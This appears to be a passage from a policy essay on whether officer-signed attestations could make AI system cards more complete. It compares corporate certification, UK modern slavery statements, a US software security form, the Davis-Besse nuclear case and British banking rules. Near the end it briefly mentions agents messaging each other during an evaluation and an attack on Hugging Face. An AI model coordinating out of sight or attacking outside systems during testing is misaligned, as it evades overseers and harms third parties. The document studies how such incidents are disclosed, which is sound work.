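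The usual solution would be to compare companies that had to certify with similar companies that didn't. The SEC's summer order, which applied only to companies with revenue above $1.2 billion, allowed this comparison for about a month, because the first banks certified on 31 July and the rule for all companies took effect on 29 August. That was long enough to study share prices, as Hirtle did with the smaller banks, but far too short to show whether one group's annual reports became more complete.

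Some studies focus more closely on certification but have the same problem. Lobo and Zhou (2006), whom Cohen and colleagues cite, found that companies reported their profits more conservatively after certification began. Executives might have been more cautious because they were nervous about signing, but the other reforms would have encouraged caution too.

*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives voluntarily certified the accounts were less likely to inflate their profits through accounting. But executives with honest accounts have less to fear from signing them, so the signature may only have revealed which companies were already careful. Similarly, if one AI developer's chief executive volunteered to sign a system card and its rivals' did not, readers could learn something about the developer, but they couldn't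 assume that the signature had improved the card.

### What accountants have that AI developers don't

Executives who certify company accounts can rely on a large body of accounting rules, which cover, for example, when a company may count a sale and how it should record a loan. Two accountants can still disagree about an estimate, but they usually agree on what they are estimating. The rules supply much of the meaning of "fair presentation" when an officer certifies the accounts. No comparable rules set how much elicitation a biology test needs, so an officer who signed the invented system card with only the score of 25 and one who insisted on reporting the 48 could both claim to be following normal practice.

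Accounts also have a built-in check, because profits eventually have to turn into cash. In Cohen and colleagues' sample, the average company took about 143 days to sell its stock and collect the money, so accruals that inflate one year's profit are likely to reverse in the next. A finance chief who exaggerates has to exaggerate again, usually by more, to keep the figures rising. An exaggerated safety claim may never be exposed this way, because models with weak safeguards and models with good ones can both go a year without causing a disaster.

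Auditors have long examined the same kinds of records at every company, under shared professional standards, and they often return to the same client year after year. Outside testers of AI models have had much less time to settle what they should examine, and developers have given them widely varying access.

The last difference is that a company that discovers a material error in its published accounts has to restate them publicly, so everyone can see which figures were wrong and for how long. AI developers sometimes revise their claims, as Anthropic did after finding the gap in its filters. But there is no general rule about when a new discovery makes an old system card wrong, or who has to announce it. A lack of corrections therefore doesn't show that a developer's cards were accurate, since the developer may never have rechecked them.

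This would also make an attestation law for AI difficult to evaluate. Rice and Weber could start with a list of companies whose accounts had turned out to be wrong and check what their executives had signed, but nobody keeps such a list for system cards.

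## What did signatures change in modern slavery and software security statements?

System cards aren't governed by anything like accounting rules, so it helps to compare them with signed documents in other fields where outsiders struggle to check a company's claims. Since 2016, large companies operating in Britain have had to publish statements about forced labour, and a director must sign them. The signature seems to have done little for the quality of the statements, but the law gave it very little force. American software suppliers had to sign a form about their security practices, but the government withdrew the form before anyone had much chance to measure its effects.

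### What a British director signs

Section 54 of the UK's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* applies to companies that do business in the UK with a turnover of at least £36 million. There are about 22,000 such companies, according to the Home Office's impact assessment for the *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026). Each must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its business and supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its homepage.

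The act lists six subjects that a statement "may" include, such as the company's policies, its checks on suppliers and the places where the risk is greatest, but a company can leave out all six. A single sentence saying that the company has taken no steps complies with the law if the board approves it, a director signs it and the homepage links to it.

Section 54 requires only one of the four parts of an attestation, a named signer. The director doesn't certify that the statement is accurate or complete, and doesn't have to ask anyone about it before signing. The section sets no penalty for a false statement. If a company ignores its duties, a minister can ask the High Court for an injunction, but Mondaq's *Modern Slavery Act* (2026) says no minister has ever used this power.

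The government relied on publicity instead. The Home Office says the law was meant to start a "race to the top", in which customers, investors and campaigners would read the statements and press companies to do more.

### Missing signatures and missing statements

Many early statements broke even the formal rules. Board Agenda (2016) reported that only 62 of the first 700 statements (9%) were explicitly approved by the board, signed by a director and available on the company's website. The count came from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that kept a register of statements. Directors had signed 474, but only 183 had board approval, according to Board Agenda. At least 291 were therefore signed by a director without recorded board approval. Companies evidently found it easier to get one director's signature than to get, or at least to record, the whole board's approval.

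The register had grown to more than 1,500 statements by March 2017. Board Agenda (2017) reported that directors had signed 69% of them, 26% mentioned board approval, and 13% met all three rules. (The article also says that only 7% had both approval and a signature, which can't be right if 13% met all three rules.)

A register of statements can't show how many companies published nothing. In *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK*, Young and Gad (2022) sampled 100 companies on the London Stock Exchange that were required to publish a statement, and found that 12 had none as of June 2021. The signature rule couldn't help with those 12, because no director had signed anything. A law on system cards could close this gap by making one officer responsible for publishing the card on time as well as for its contents.

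### Signed by the chief executive, but superficial

Almost all the statements that Young and Gad found did have a senior signature. The chief executive or the chair had signed 80% of them and another board member had signed 12%. Young and Gad took this as a sign that boards were paying more attention to the subject. They nevertheless described the statements as "largely descriptive and superficial". This table shows how many gave useful information on some of the subjects they assessed:

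| What the company disclosed | Share |
|---|---|
| An informative description of its policies | 46% |
| A clear account of slavery concerns in its structure and supply chains | 42% |
| New and emerging issues | 37% |
| An action plan based on the risks it had found | 28% |
| Results against its own performance indicators | About 25% |
| Decisions it had made because of those results | 12% |
| A long-term plan | 12% |

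Companies were better at describing their policies than at showing that the policies worked. Similarly, more AI developers list their safeguards than publish tests of how well those safeguards work.

Rushed preparation may explain why so many chief executives signed such thin statements. In *How do we improve modern slavery reporting*, published by the accountancy body ICAEW, its head of modern slavery, Dipak Vashi, says that many big companies hand the job to a junior associate two days before the deadline. A board member contributes something at the last minute, and then somebody signs. If that is typical, the signature comes too late to affect the content. A director can still refuse to sign, but there is no time left to have the factories checked.

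The annual reports of the same 100 companies also suggest many boards gave the subject little thought. Only 14% linked to the modern slavery statement, and 13 companies described internal controls for overseeing human rights and slavery.

The statements improved somewhat. Young and Gad found more information in most areas than a 2018 review of Britain's 100 largest listed companies had, even though their sample included smaller companies, which usually disclose less. But the law had required a director's signature throughout, so the signature rule alone is a poor explanation for the change.

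Researchers couldn't use Young and Gad's sample to separate the effect of the signature from the effect of having to publish, because only about seven statements lacked a board member's signature. The 2017 register had several hundred unsigned statements, but careful companies were probably more likely both to sign and to write a good statement, so a comparison could credit the signature with differences that came from the companies themselves.

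A more informative study would follow the same companies over several years and see whether their statements change when a chief executive takes over the signing from a junior director. The data for this may exist. *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act* (Carle and Brewer, 2023) examined more than 30,000 entries in a British register from 2020 to 2022, though it studied the effect of official outreach to companies.

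Even a good comparison of this kind would not measure whether the statements are accurate. Young and Gad graded how much the companies disclosed, so a company could score well by describing checks it never carried out. Somebody has to visit a supplier to find out whether it returns its workers' passports.

### A stricter signature in the 2026 bill

The Immigration and Asylum Bill would give the signature more weight. The government introduced it in June 2026, and the House of Commons passed it in November by 290 votes to 94, according to Business Standard's *UK passes Immigration Bill*. It still has to pass the House of Lords.

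Quinn Emanuel's *Amendments to the Modern Slavery Act 2015* (2026) describes the bill as introduced. The person signing would have to declare the statement "accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief". The statement would have to cover six subjects, and a company that had done nothing about one of them would have to say so and explain why. Companies would have six months from the end of their financial year to publish. The maximum fine would be £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher.

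The declaration by itself would do little for completeness. A statement can be perfectly accurate and not mention that police raided a supplier's factory.

The duty to explain gaps looks more useful. At the moment, a company that never checks its suppliers can leave the subject out. Under the bill, it would have to say that it makes no checks, and a director would have to sign the admission. Mondaq expects boards to ask questions if managers bring them a statement that says the company hasn't looked for slavery because it didn't think it necessary. A law on system cards could likewise make developers give a reason for each test they hadn't run.

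The director who signs would risk less than an American finance chief does, because the bill creates no personal offence for the signer and any fine would fall on the organisation. DLA Piper (2026) thinks campaign groups may single out the signer, which could worry some directors more than a fine on the company. But a parent company could approve a statement for its subsidiaries, and Mondaq points out that the signer might then know little about the policies it describes.

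The bill leaves much of the detail to ministers, who would set out later how they decide on fines. It makes an exception for organisations with a "reasonable excuse". A company might argue that it had one if its director honestly believed a false statement, and that argument would depend heavily on whether the director had to have asked anyone first.

The reform will be hard to evaluate if all its parts start at once, because better statements could result from the declaration, the required subjects, the deadline or the fines. Ministers will choose the starting date, and if they can set different dates for different parts, they could bring in the declaration a year before the fines. The Home Office doesn't seem to be planning to measure accuracy, so a company could meet its criteria with a well-organised statement that wasn't true. The department will look for more statements on the central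 register, fines that lead companies to publish, coverage of all six subjects, and the first statements from public bodies, which the bill would also cover.

Solicitors Journal's *Modern slavery reform* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that companies would still only have to disclose what they do about forced labour, not to act. The government seems to agree in part. In *Responsible Business Conduct* (Reynolds, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 4 November, the business secretary called the present system "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures" and promised a separate law requiring the largest businesses to identify, assess and address human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains.

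This would add the duty to investigate that the signature lacks, so a director could no longer sign in ignorance. But the duty would apply only to companies with a turnover above £350 million. A company with a turnover of £100 million would have to sign for the accuracy of its statement without any duty to investigate first.

### A security form for the US government

The American form asked software suppliers to confirm a fixed list of practices instead of writing their own accounts. In September 2022, after cyberattacks had made the government worry about the software it bought, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from a software producer before using its products. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency developed a standard version, the Common Form, which the White House approved in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's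 *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements* (2026).

The supplier's chief executive, or an employee they had chosen, signed to confirm that the company followed certain secure development practices. These included protecting the systems it used to build its software and checking the software for known vulnerabilities. The practices came from a longer list by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

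A fixed list makes it easy to see who has signed and who hasn't, and a supplier can't hide a bad answer in a long document. But an agency could learn very little from the form about any particular product. Two suppliers could truthfully confirm that they checked for vulnerabilities even if one had found three and the other 3,000. Suppliers gave the forms to the government and didn't have to publish them, so the signature didn't inform the public.

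A supplier that couldn't confirm a practice could identify it, describe how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and submit a dated plan to fix the problem. The agency could then decide whether to keep using the software, so an honest supplier would not automatically lose the customer. The sworn statements of 2002 gave finance chiefs a similar option. With such an option, an AI officer could sign a system card that lists an exception, such as an unfinished laboratory trial and the date when the developer expects results.

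The option works only if a company risks more by signing a false statement than by honestly declaring an exception. The main threat to suppliers came from the False Claims Act. Under the Act, a company that knowingly uses a false statement to get government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive can't protect the company by refusing to ask questions. Employees who know about a false statement can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

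Suppose a supplier would make a profit of $3 million on a $10 million contract, and would lose the contract if it admitted to a missing practice. If a court decided that the software was worthless to the government, the damages could reach $30 million. Leaving aside the additional penalties, a 10% chance of being caught would cancel out the profit:

0.1 × $30 million = $3 million

But the software might have worked well enough despite the missing practice. If the court put the government's loss at only $1 million, the damages would be $3 million, and a supplier certain to be caught would break even. The threat therefore depends heavily on how a court values a broken promise about security.

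The Justice Department has used the act against contractors it accused of overstating their cybersecurity, and several have paid to settle. Those cases mostly concerned other promises, such as how a contractor protected government data on its own computers, so they are weak evidence of whether suppliers filled in the Common Form honestly. Companies also often settle without admitting wrongdoing.

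An AI developer that won a federal contract with false safety claims could be sued under the same law. But the act protects the government's money, so a member of the public who relied on a misleading system card couldn't use the act to recover their own losses.

### Why the White House withdrew the form

On 23 January 2026, 22 months after the White House approved the form, OMB's director, Russell Vought, cancelled the requirement. His four-paragraph memorandum left agencies free to keep using the form, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, which many in the industry had taken as a sign of its opinion of the form.

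Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes Vought's reasons for the rescission. He called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real spending on security. He also said it distracted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and failed to address the danger of insecure hardware.

The complaint about hardware is a reason to add hardware requirements, but it isn't evidence of whether the software form worked. The complaint about the burden is open to dispute. Steve Lipner runs SAFECode, a software industry group that might have been expected to welcome the change. He writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group didn't find the form "especially burdensome", because a company with a mature security programme will almost certainly meet NIST's requirements and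 produce the records anyway. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices.

But if good companies could sign without changing anything, as Lipner's defence holds, the form can only have improved security at companies with weaker programmes, which are also the ones that would have found it burdensome. A small supplier that had to start scanning its code might reasonably complain about the cost, but that cost would also be evidence that the form was having an effect.

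The claim that the form was "unproven" is harder to answer, because twenty-two months is a short time to change how companies write software, let alone to see whether it becomes harder to attack. But the reasons Mayer Brown quotes include no evidence that suppliers signed falsely or that the form made software less secure. Vought had grounds for saying that nobody had demonstrated a benefit, although that doesn't show there was none.

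Morrison Foerster expects the new policy to create more uncertainty for suppliers, because each agency can now ask for something different. But an agency that knows what it needs can ask better questions than those on a general form. For example, it might ask a supplier of tax software for test results, which would be more useful than a chief executive's word that somebody had run the tests.

If some agencies keep the form and others drop it, researchers might be able to compare the two groups for the first time. They could also measure the outcome more directly than with modern slavery statements, because security researchers keep finding flaws in software long after the supplier has signed the form. But suppliers often sell the same product to several agencies, so one agency that still requires the form could keep the supplier's practices in place for all of them.

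The old rule also introduced the required practices and the signature together, so a decline in security after January 2026 wouldn't show which had mattered. An agency could test the signature's effect by requiring the same practices and evidence from all its new suppliers, and asking a randomly chosen half for the chief executive's signature too.

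## What did duties of completeness change in nuclear power and banking?

Hardly anyone checks the facts behind a modern slavery statement, but American nuclear regulators can inspect a reactor, and British banking supervisors can demand a bank's internal files. Both also enforce a duty on companies to tell them important information. Even so, in 2001 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio sent its regulator a series of letters that hid how little of the reactor's lid its engineers had been able to see. Federal rules required a sworn signature, and several of the staff who reviewed the letters knew about the problem. In British banking, most of the evidence that personal responsibility has improved behaviour comes from the banks themselves.

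### The nuclear rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. Its rule *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires both the information an operator gives the commission and the records it must keep to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A false entry in a maintenance log therefore breaks the rule even if the NRC never asks to see it. A similar rule for AI developers could cover the records of a biology test as well as the system card.

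The rule doesn't mention what the operator knew, so an honest mistake can violate it, but the operator's knowledge affects the punishment. NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005), the notice that set out the penalties for Davis-Besse, lists two violations of the completeness rule that were not willful and attaches no fine to either.

Operators must also volunteer information with significant implications for public health and safety, within two working days. But this duty covers only information that the operator has identified as significant, so an operator that never works out what a rust-coloured deposit means does not have to report it under this rule. California's deadline for reporting AI incidents has a similar gap.

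The standard is still in use. The eCFR's *§ 53.070 Completeness and accuracy of information* applies it, in almost the same words, to companies licensed under a newer part of the NRC's rules.

### What the engineers could see

At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, mostly to carry the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode the lid if the water leaks out. Every two years, when the plant shut down to refuel, engineers looked for leaks by pushing a camera through small holes around the edge of the lid, but they could not see the very top.

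The Sixth Circuit appeals court's decision in one of the later criminal cases, *USA v. David Geisen* (2010), describes what they found. In 1996 an engineer, Prasoon Goyal, estimated that he had managed to inspect 50% or 60% of the lid. He suggested changes such as access doors, but the company never made them. In 1998 an uneven layer of boric acid covered most of the lid. By 2000 the deposits were so thick that the camera wouldn't go into five of the 18 holes. Workers sprayed the lid with hot water and knocked off lumps with metal bars, but left some deposits behind.

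More than 16 months before the company wrote to the NRC about the lid, the system engineer signed a work log recording that the crew had done that cleaning "without deviation". The log was false, so a senior officer who later relied on it would have been misinformed.

In 2001 engineers at a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles. Such cracks could cause a nozzle to shoot out of the lid. That August, the NRC asked operators to describe their inspections from the previous four years, including anything that had limited their view of the bare metal. Plants at high risk that didn't plan to inspect by 31 December had to justify waiting. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until the plant refuelled in spring 2002.

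### How the limits got left out

Rodney Cook, a contractor, coordinated the reply. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had directed the cleaning in 2000, supplied the account of the inspections. His first draft claimed that engineers had inspected 95% of the nozzles that year. The figure became a "majority" after Goyal questioned it, then 90% after Cook asked what "majority" meant, but Goyal still had doubts.

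Other warnings reached Dale Miller, a compliance supervisor, according to an order the NRC (2006) issued against him. An email on 28 August pointed out that the draft gave the impression that engineers could look at every nozzle. Another, two days later, warned that the reply did not mention that the inspection holes prevented a complete examination, and that management needed to know. Miller approved the reply the same day.

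He later told investigators that he had looked up "impede" in the dictionary and found that it meant to obstruct or hinder. He decided that the small holes, the curve of the lid and the narrow gap above it might hinder an inspection but didn't obstruct one, although either would count as impeding it under that definition.

In the letter, sent on 4 September, FirstEnergy stated that the gap above the lid "does not impede visual inspection" and mentioned "some accumulation" of boric acid in 2000. It didn't mention that heavy deposits had blocked the view in both 1998 and 2000. The NRC had asked directly about such limits, so the omission implied there were none. A developer can do the same in a system card by answering a question about dangerous capabilities with a test result without mentioning that the test often failed to run properly.

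Cook (2001), in *Serial 2731 8-23-01 Prasoon's comments and resolution*, circulated a draft of this letter that includes the sworn statement. In the statement, Guy Campbell, FirstEnergy's vice-president for nuclear power, would affirm before a notary that the contents were true "to the best of my knowledge, information and belief". In FirstEnergy's draft of a late-November letter, *Supplemental Information Regarding Inspection Plans and Commitments*, the director of work management would sign on Campbell's behalf.

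The oath was backed by a form of sub-certification. Staff who had written or reviewed a letter signed and dated its cover document, called a green sheet. David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, signed the first one for himself and for his boss, Steven Moffitt. Goyal testified that he was uncomfortable signing because the letter misrepresented how thorough the inspections had been, but he eventually signed too. A senior officer who looked only at the signatures would have concluded that Goyal agreed with the letter.

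### Forty-five nozzles, or five

The NRC wasn't satisfied, and in late September it urged the company to consider shutting down early. On 17 October FirstEnergy sent it a table listing what engineers had seen at each nozzle in each inspection. At Geisen's trial, an expert for the government went through the same inspection videos and counted again. The last column shows how many nozzles he thought engineers could see well enough for the kind of examination the NRC had asked about:

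| Inspection | Nozzles seen, according to the company | Nozzles visible, according to the expert | Visible well enough for a proper examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The company's figure for 2000 was almost twice the 23 nozzles the expert could see. Even an honest count of visible nozzles would have misled the NRC, because engineers could properly examine only five of the 23. The Sixth Circuit notes that the company's letter didn't distinguish between viewing a nozzle and examining it properly.

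Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model completed none of the 45 dangerous tasks it was given. In 40 of those tests, the software the model needed had crashed. The statement is true, but only five of the tests could have detected the danger. To be complete, the card would also have to report the 40 crashes.

The missing limits also undermined FirstEnergy's risk calculation. The company assumed that no nozzle was leaking at the time of the 1996 inspection, so a crack could have started in May 1996 at the earliest. In the worst case, it calculated, a crack would take seven and a half years to become unsafe:

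May 1996 + 7.5 years = November 2003

This seemed to leave plenty of time before the spring of 2002. But by the expert's count, engineers had properly seen only 28 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, so the calculation had no reliable starting date for the other 41. An AI developer can make the same mistake if it relies on an old test that poorly elicited an earlier model's capabilities, treats the result as proof that the model was safe, and then argues that the new model is only slightly more capable.

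### The regulator watched the videos

NRC staff could ask for the videos instead of relying on FirstEnergy's written account. On 8 November Geisen showed them excerpts. Allen Hiser, an NRC official who attended, testified that Geisen controlled the remote and jumped between parts of the tape. He also testified that Geisen told them he wouldn't bother to show the 2000 tape because it was even worse than the one they were watching. Geisen testified that he had shown them all of the 1996 video. Hiser said he had no idea whether Geisen had skipped the worst parts on purpose.

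Six days later, Siemaszko met NRC staff to go over the inspections and assured them that the work had been sufficient. When Hiser watched the tapes again during the investigation in 2002, he saw far more boric acid than he had expected.

If Hiser's account is right, the regulator had been told that worse evidence existed and still didn't recognize its significance. Access to records is much less useful when the company chooses which parts to show. Outside testers of AI models face the same problem, because a developer that hands over 10,000 transcripts and then guides the testers to 50 has technically disclosed everything.

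But the NRC's persistence led FirstEnergy to bring its shutdown forward to 16 February 2002, in return for permission to keep running until then. The company also agreed to check every nozzle, both by eye and with instruments that can detect cracks inside the metal. In early March, workers found that acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, roughly a quarter of an inch thick, was still holding back the reactor's pressurized water. According to the Sixth Circuit, the workers found the cavity by chance, when a cracked nozzle moved.

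The lining held and there was no accident. But the NRC says it would have acted immediately to shut down the plant if it had known about the leak.

### A small fine for the letters

In April 2005, the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, the largest in its history, and FirstEnergy paid it in full. But $5 million of that was for running the reactor with a leak. Only $120,000 was for the false letters to the regulator, and another $110,000 was for the false cleaning records.

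A criminal settlement cost the company much more. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), FirstEnergy Nuclear admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. It agreed to pay more than $23 million in fines and spend $4.3 million on community projects, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case. They said the financial penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspection.

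The delay from 31 December to 16 February lasted 47 days. If the fines roughly matched the revenue, the company earned about this much for each extra day:

$23 million ÷ 47 ≈ $490,000

At that rate, the NRC's fine for the letters was worth about six hours of operation. Even the larger penalty would only have cancelled out the gain from the delay, so a company that thought it might not be caught would still have expected to profit. The corrosion itself was probably a bigger financial threat, since the NRC didn't agree that the plant was ready to restart until March 2004.

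### What happened to the people who signed

Prosecutors indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook in January 2006. They did not indict Campbell, whose oath, as drafted, covered only what he knew and believed. The main outcomes were:

| Person | Part in the letters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| David Geisen | Reviewed and approved them | Conviction, three years' probation, $7,500 fine |
| Andrew Siemaszko | Supplied the inspection results | Conviction, three years' probation, $4,500 fine |
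| Rodney Cook | Coordinated the replies | Acquittal |
| Prasoon Goyal | Objected to a draft, then signed | Dismissal, deferred prosecution |
| Dale Miller | Approved the first letter | Order from the NRC banning him for five years |

Geisen also received four months of home confinement, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Siemaszko would have been out of the nuclear industry for almost eight years by the time the NRC's ban ended, according to its *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case* (2009). For an engineer, that was surely a heavier punishment than the fine. The NRC (2006) also issued an order against Moffitt.

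Goyal's case suggests a risk in sub-certification. He raised the right objections but still lost his job because his name was on the documents. An engineer who learned from this might refuse to sign, which would be useful, but might also stop putting objections in emails.

Geisen argued that he had believed what his staff told him. The judge told the jury that it could convict him if he had been aware of a high probability that the statements were false and had deliberately avoided finding out, but not if he had only been careless or foolish. The jury convicted him on three counts, in what the judge called a close case, and the appeal court upheld the verdict in July 2010.

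The NRC's staff had banned Geisen from the industry for five years, but a panel of the agency's judges set the ban aside. The commission upheld the panel's decision in August 2010, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011). After nearly nine years, two official bodies had reached opposite results about the same manager and the same letters. An AI executive who claimed not to have known about a bad test result could expect a similar dispute.

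### Did the oath or the rule make any difference?

The oath did not stop FirstEnergy from sending the letters. Prosecutors did not need it to convict Geisen, because the general law against knowingly deceiving a federal agency does not require a sworn statement. The green sheets were more useful because they showed who had approved each letter.

The completeness rule made the omissions much easier to punish, though it didn't prevent them either. The NRC could compare the letters sentence by sentence with the company's own reports, and it could treat "some accumulation" as a violation without having to show that the phrase was a lie. The rule would have been much weaker without the earlier question about limits on the inspections, and without investigators who could read internal emails and interview staff under oath.

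A proper inspection of the lid finally revealed the corrosion. Nobody had seen the cavity in 2001, so even honest paperwork could not have described it. Complete paperwork would have shown only that nobody had been able to look, but that would have been enough for the NRC to demand an inspection sooner.

The Davis-Besse case can't show how often the rule works, because an operator that admitted the limits of its inspections and shut down early would not have ended up in court.

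### Named managers in British banks

British regulators penalized few senior bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, partly because it was hard to show who had been responsible for decisions made by committees. They tried to settle responsibility in advance through the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Under the regime, regulators have a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager at a bank, listing the parts of the business that person is in charge of. At Davis-Besse, such a statement could have shown, before the first letter went out, which manager was responsible for the letter's account of the inspections.

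If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the manager responsible for that part of the business only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This is easier than proving that the manager knew about it. A manager who never asked about an obvious risk may have failed to take reasonable steps, whereas Geisen's jury had to find that he knew the truth or deliberately avoided learning it.

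Senior managers at banks must also disclose anything that the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about. They can't avoid this duty by deciding that a fact is unimportant, whereas the nuclear duty to volunteer information depends on what the operator has identified as significant.

Supervisors also sometimes ask a senior person to attest in writing, for example, that the bank has fixed a particular weakness by a certain date. Such an attestation is much narrower than one covering a whole system card. It is probably also more reliable, because the supervisor already knows about the weakness, decides what the statement must cover and can check whether it is true.

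### What the banks say, and two cases

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published an evaluation of the regime in December 2020. A large majority of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. But the firms were reporting on themselves to their own supervisor. A manager who now keeps careful notes of every decision might also be making better decisions or only preparing a defence.

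The regulators have publicly fined only a handful of senior managers under the regime. Managers may be behaving well, or cases may be hard to prove. Either way, any one manager faces little threat of a fine, although losing the regulators' approval to hold a senior job may worry them more.

One of those fines shows how a manager can fail by trusting somebody else's assurance. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier running the system was ready. The regulator did not have to show that he lied or knew the system would fail. An AI executive under a similar rule could be penalized for accepting a testing team's assurance that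 its test environment was cut off from the internet.

The closest banking parallel to Davis-Besse is the case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. In 2019 the bank wrote to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. Staley approved the letter but didn't write it. The authority found the letter misleading about how close the two men had been and when they had last been in contact. It fined Staley and banned him from senior financial jobs. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million. Staley's approval made him answerable for the letter, but the authority could show that the letter was misleading because it had obtained emails between the two men.

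In July 2025 the government and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime, aiming eventually to halve its burden on firms. One proposal would let firms submit updated statements of responsibilities periodically instead of after every significant change. That would save some paperwork, but when something went wrong, the regulators' record of who was in charge would sometimes be out of date.

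## What would an officer or board need before signing a system card?

British regulators fined TSB's chief information officer for assuming too readily that a supplier was prepared, so an AI executive asked to sign a system card should want to know what to check and what the signature covers. A carefully worded attestation can settle both, but only if the company also has a way to get bad results to the signer.

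### A model attestation

This draft is for the invented developer whose model scored 25 on a biology test in one setting and 48 in another:

> I, [name], chief executive of [developer], make this statement about the system card published on 1 March and the model version it identifies. The statement covers the model, its safeguards and our test results as of 26 February. I have read the register of tests, the signed statements of the people who led them, and every unresolved objection. An annex lists the documents I read and the people I questioned. After this inquiry, I believe that the card gives a fair picture of the model's risks and includes every result known to the company that an independent safety expert would consider important. The card names each planned or required test that we did not run, did not finish, or ran with known weaknesses, and gives the reason. It also marks every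 redaction and states the ground for it, and the remaining text is not misleading without the redacted material. If we find that the card was materially wrong or incomplete on 26 February, we will publish a correction within four working days.

The date in clause 1 gives the search an end point, since teams keep testing a model while others write about it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar date for risk reports. A report may include information from after that date, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the newer information is complete. A developer could abuse the cut-off by setting it just before a worrying test, so the officer should also confirm on the morning of release that nothing important has emerged since the cut-off.

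The card must also identify the right model, because a score from an early version may understate what the released one can do. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that AI systems carry versioned, machine-readable records of their properties. The record of a small model trained to imitate a larger one would link to the larger model's record. A system card could use such links to show which model produced each score.

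Clause 2 is limited to a belief formed after inquiry, as in the air-permit rule, because no chief executive can personally know that 200 scores are right. It also specifies a reader, and Anthropic already uses a similar one to decide whether a risk report is "significantly redacted". That decision depends partly on whether the redactions remove information "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important". Anthropic could easily extend that test to everything it leaves out.

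The annex in clause 3 is modelled on the signer's list of materials in the amended version of California's vetoed bill.

Clause 4 would reveal weaknesses that a company has recorded only internally. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques and said it had disclosed these limitations in its internal capability report. An officer preparing to sign would have read that report.

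Colleagues could contradict a false claim about redactions under clause 5. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the final risk report in full.

Clause 6 requires corrections but not updates. If the biology team had the 48 before 26 February, the card was wrong when the officer signed it. If a customer reaches 48 in May with tools that didn't exist in February, the developer should publish an update, but the officer's statement was true when signed. The four-day limit comes from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The blueprint would apply the limit to confidential reports of material changes in how far a developer has automated its own research. Anthropic generally reports changes to its safeguards in its next risk report, which could be months away.

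### How a score of 48 reaches the signer

Suppose the biology team gets a score of 48 on 10 February, above the framework's threshold of 40, but the draft card reports only a score of 25.

Each score should have a register entry that the testing software creates before the test starts. The entry records the model version, the settings and the name of the person in charge, and the software adds the result afterwards. Because the entry exists before anyone knows the score, nobody can quietly dismiss a bad run as a rehearsal. If the register lists 212 tests started and 205 finished, the signer can ask about the other seven without knowing any biology.

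The register should also include safety incidents, even those that look minor. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, a team at OpenAI noticed agents messaging each other as early as May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. An officer told only about incidents already judged serious might not have heard about either of these.

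The head of the biology team then signs a statement that the team tried four settings, that the scores were 22, 25, 31 and 48, and that there are no other results, including unregistered ones on somebody's laptop. The form needs a space for reservations like the ones Prasoon Goyal had at Davis-Besse. The team head might write there that a few more weeks of work would probably raise the score of 48.

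Next, a disclosure committee compares the draft card with the register. Many American public companies use such a committee to decide what belongs in their financial reports. This one might include the heads of testing, security and legal affairs, and somebody from the product team, who shouldn't chair it. The product manager objects to printing the 48, and the committee decides to print it alongside the objection. The developer decides separately, under its framework, whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

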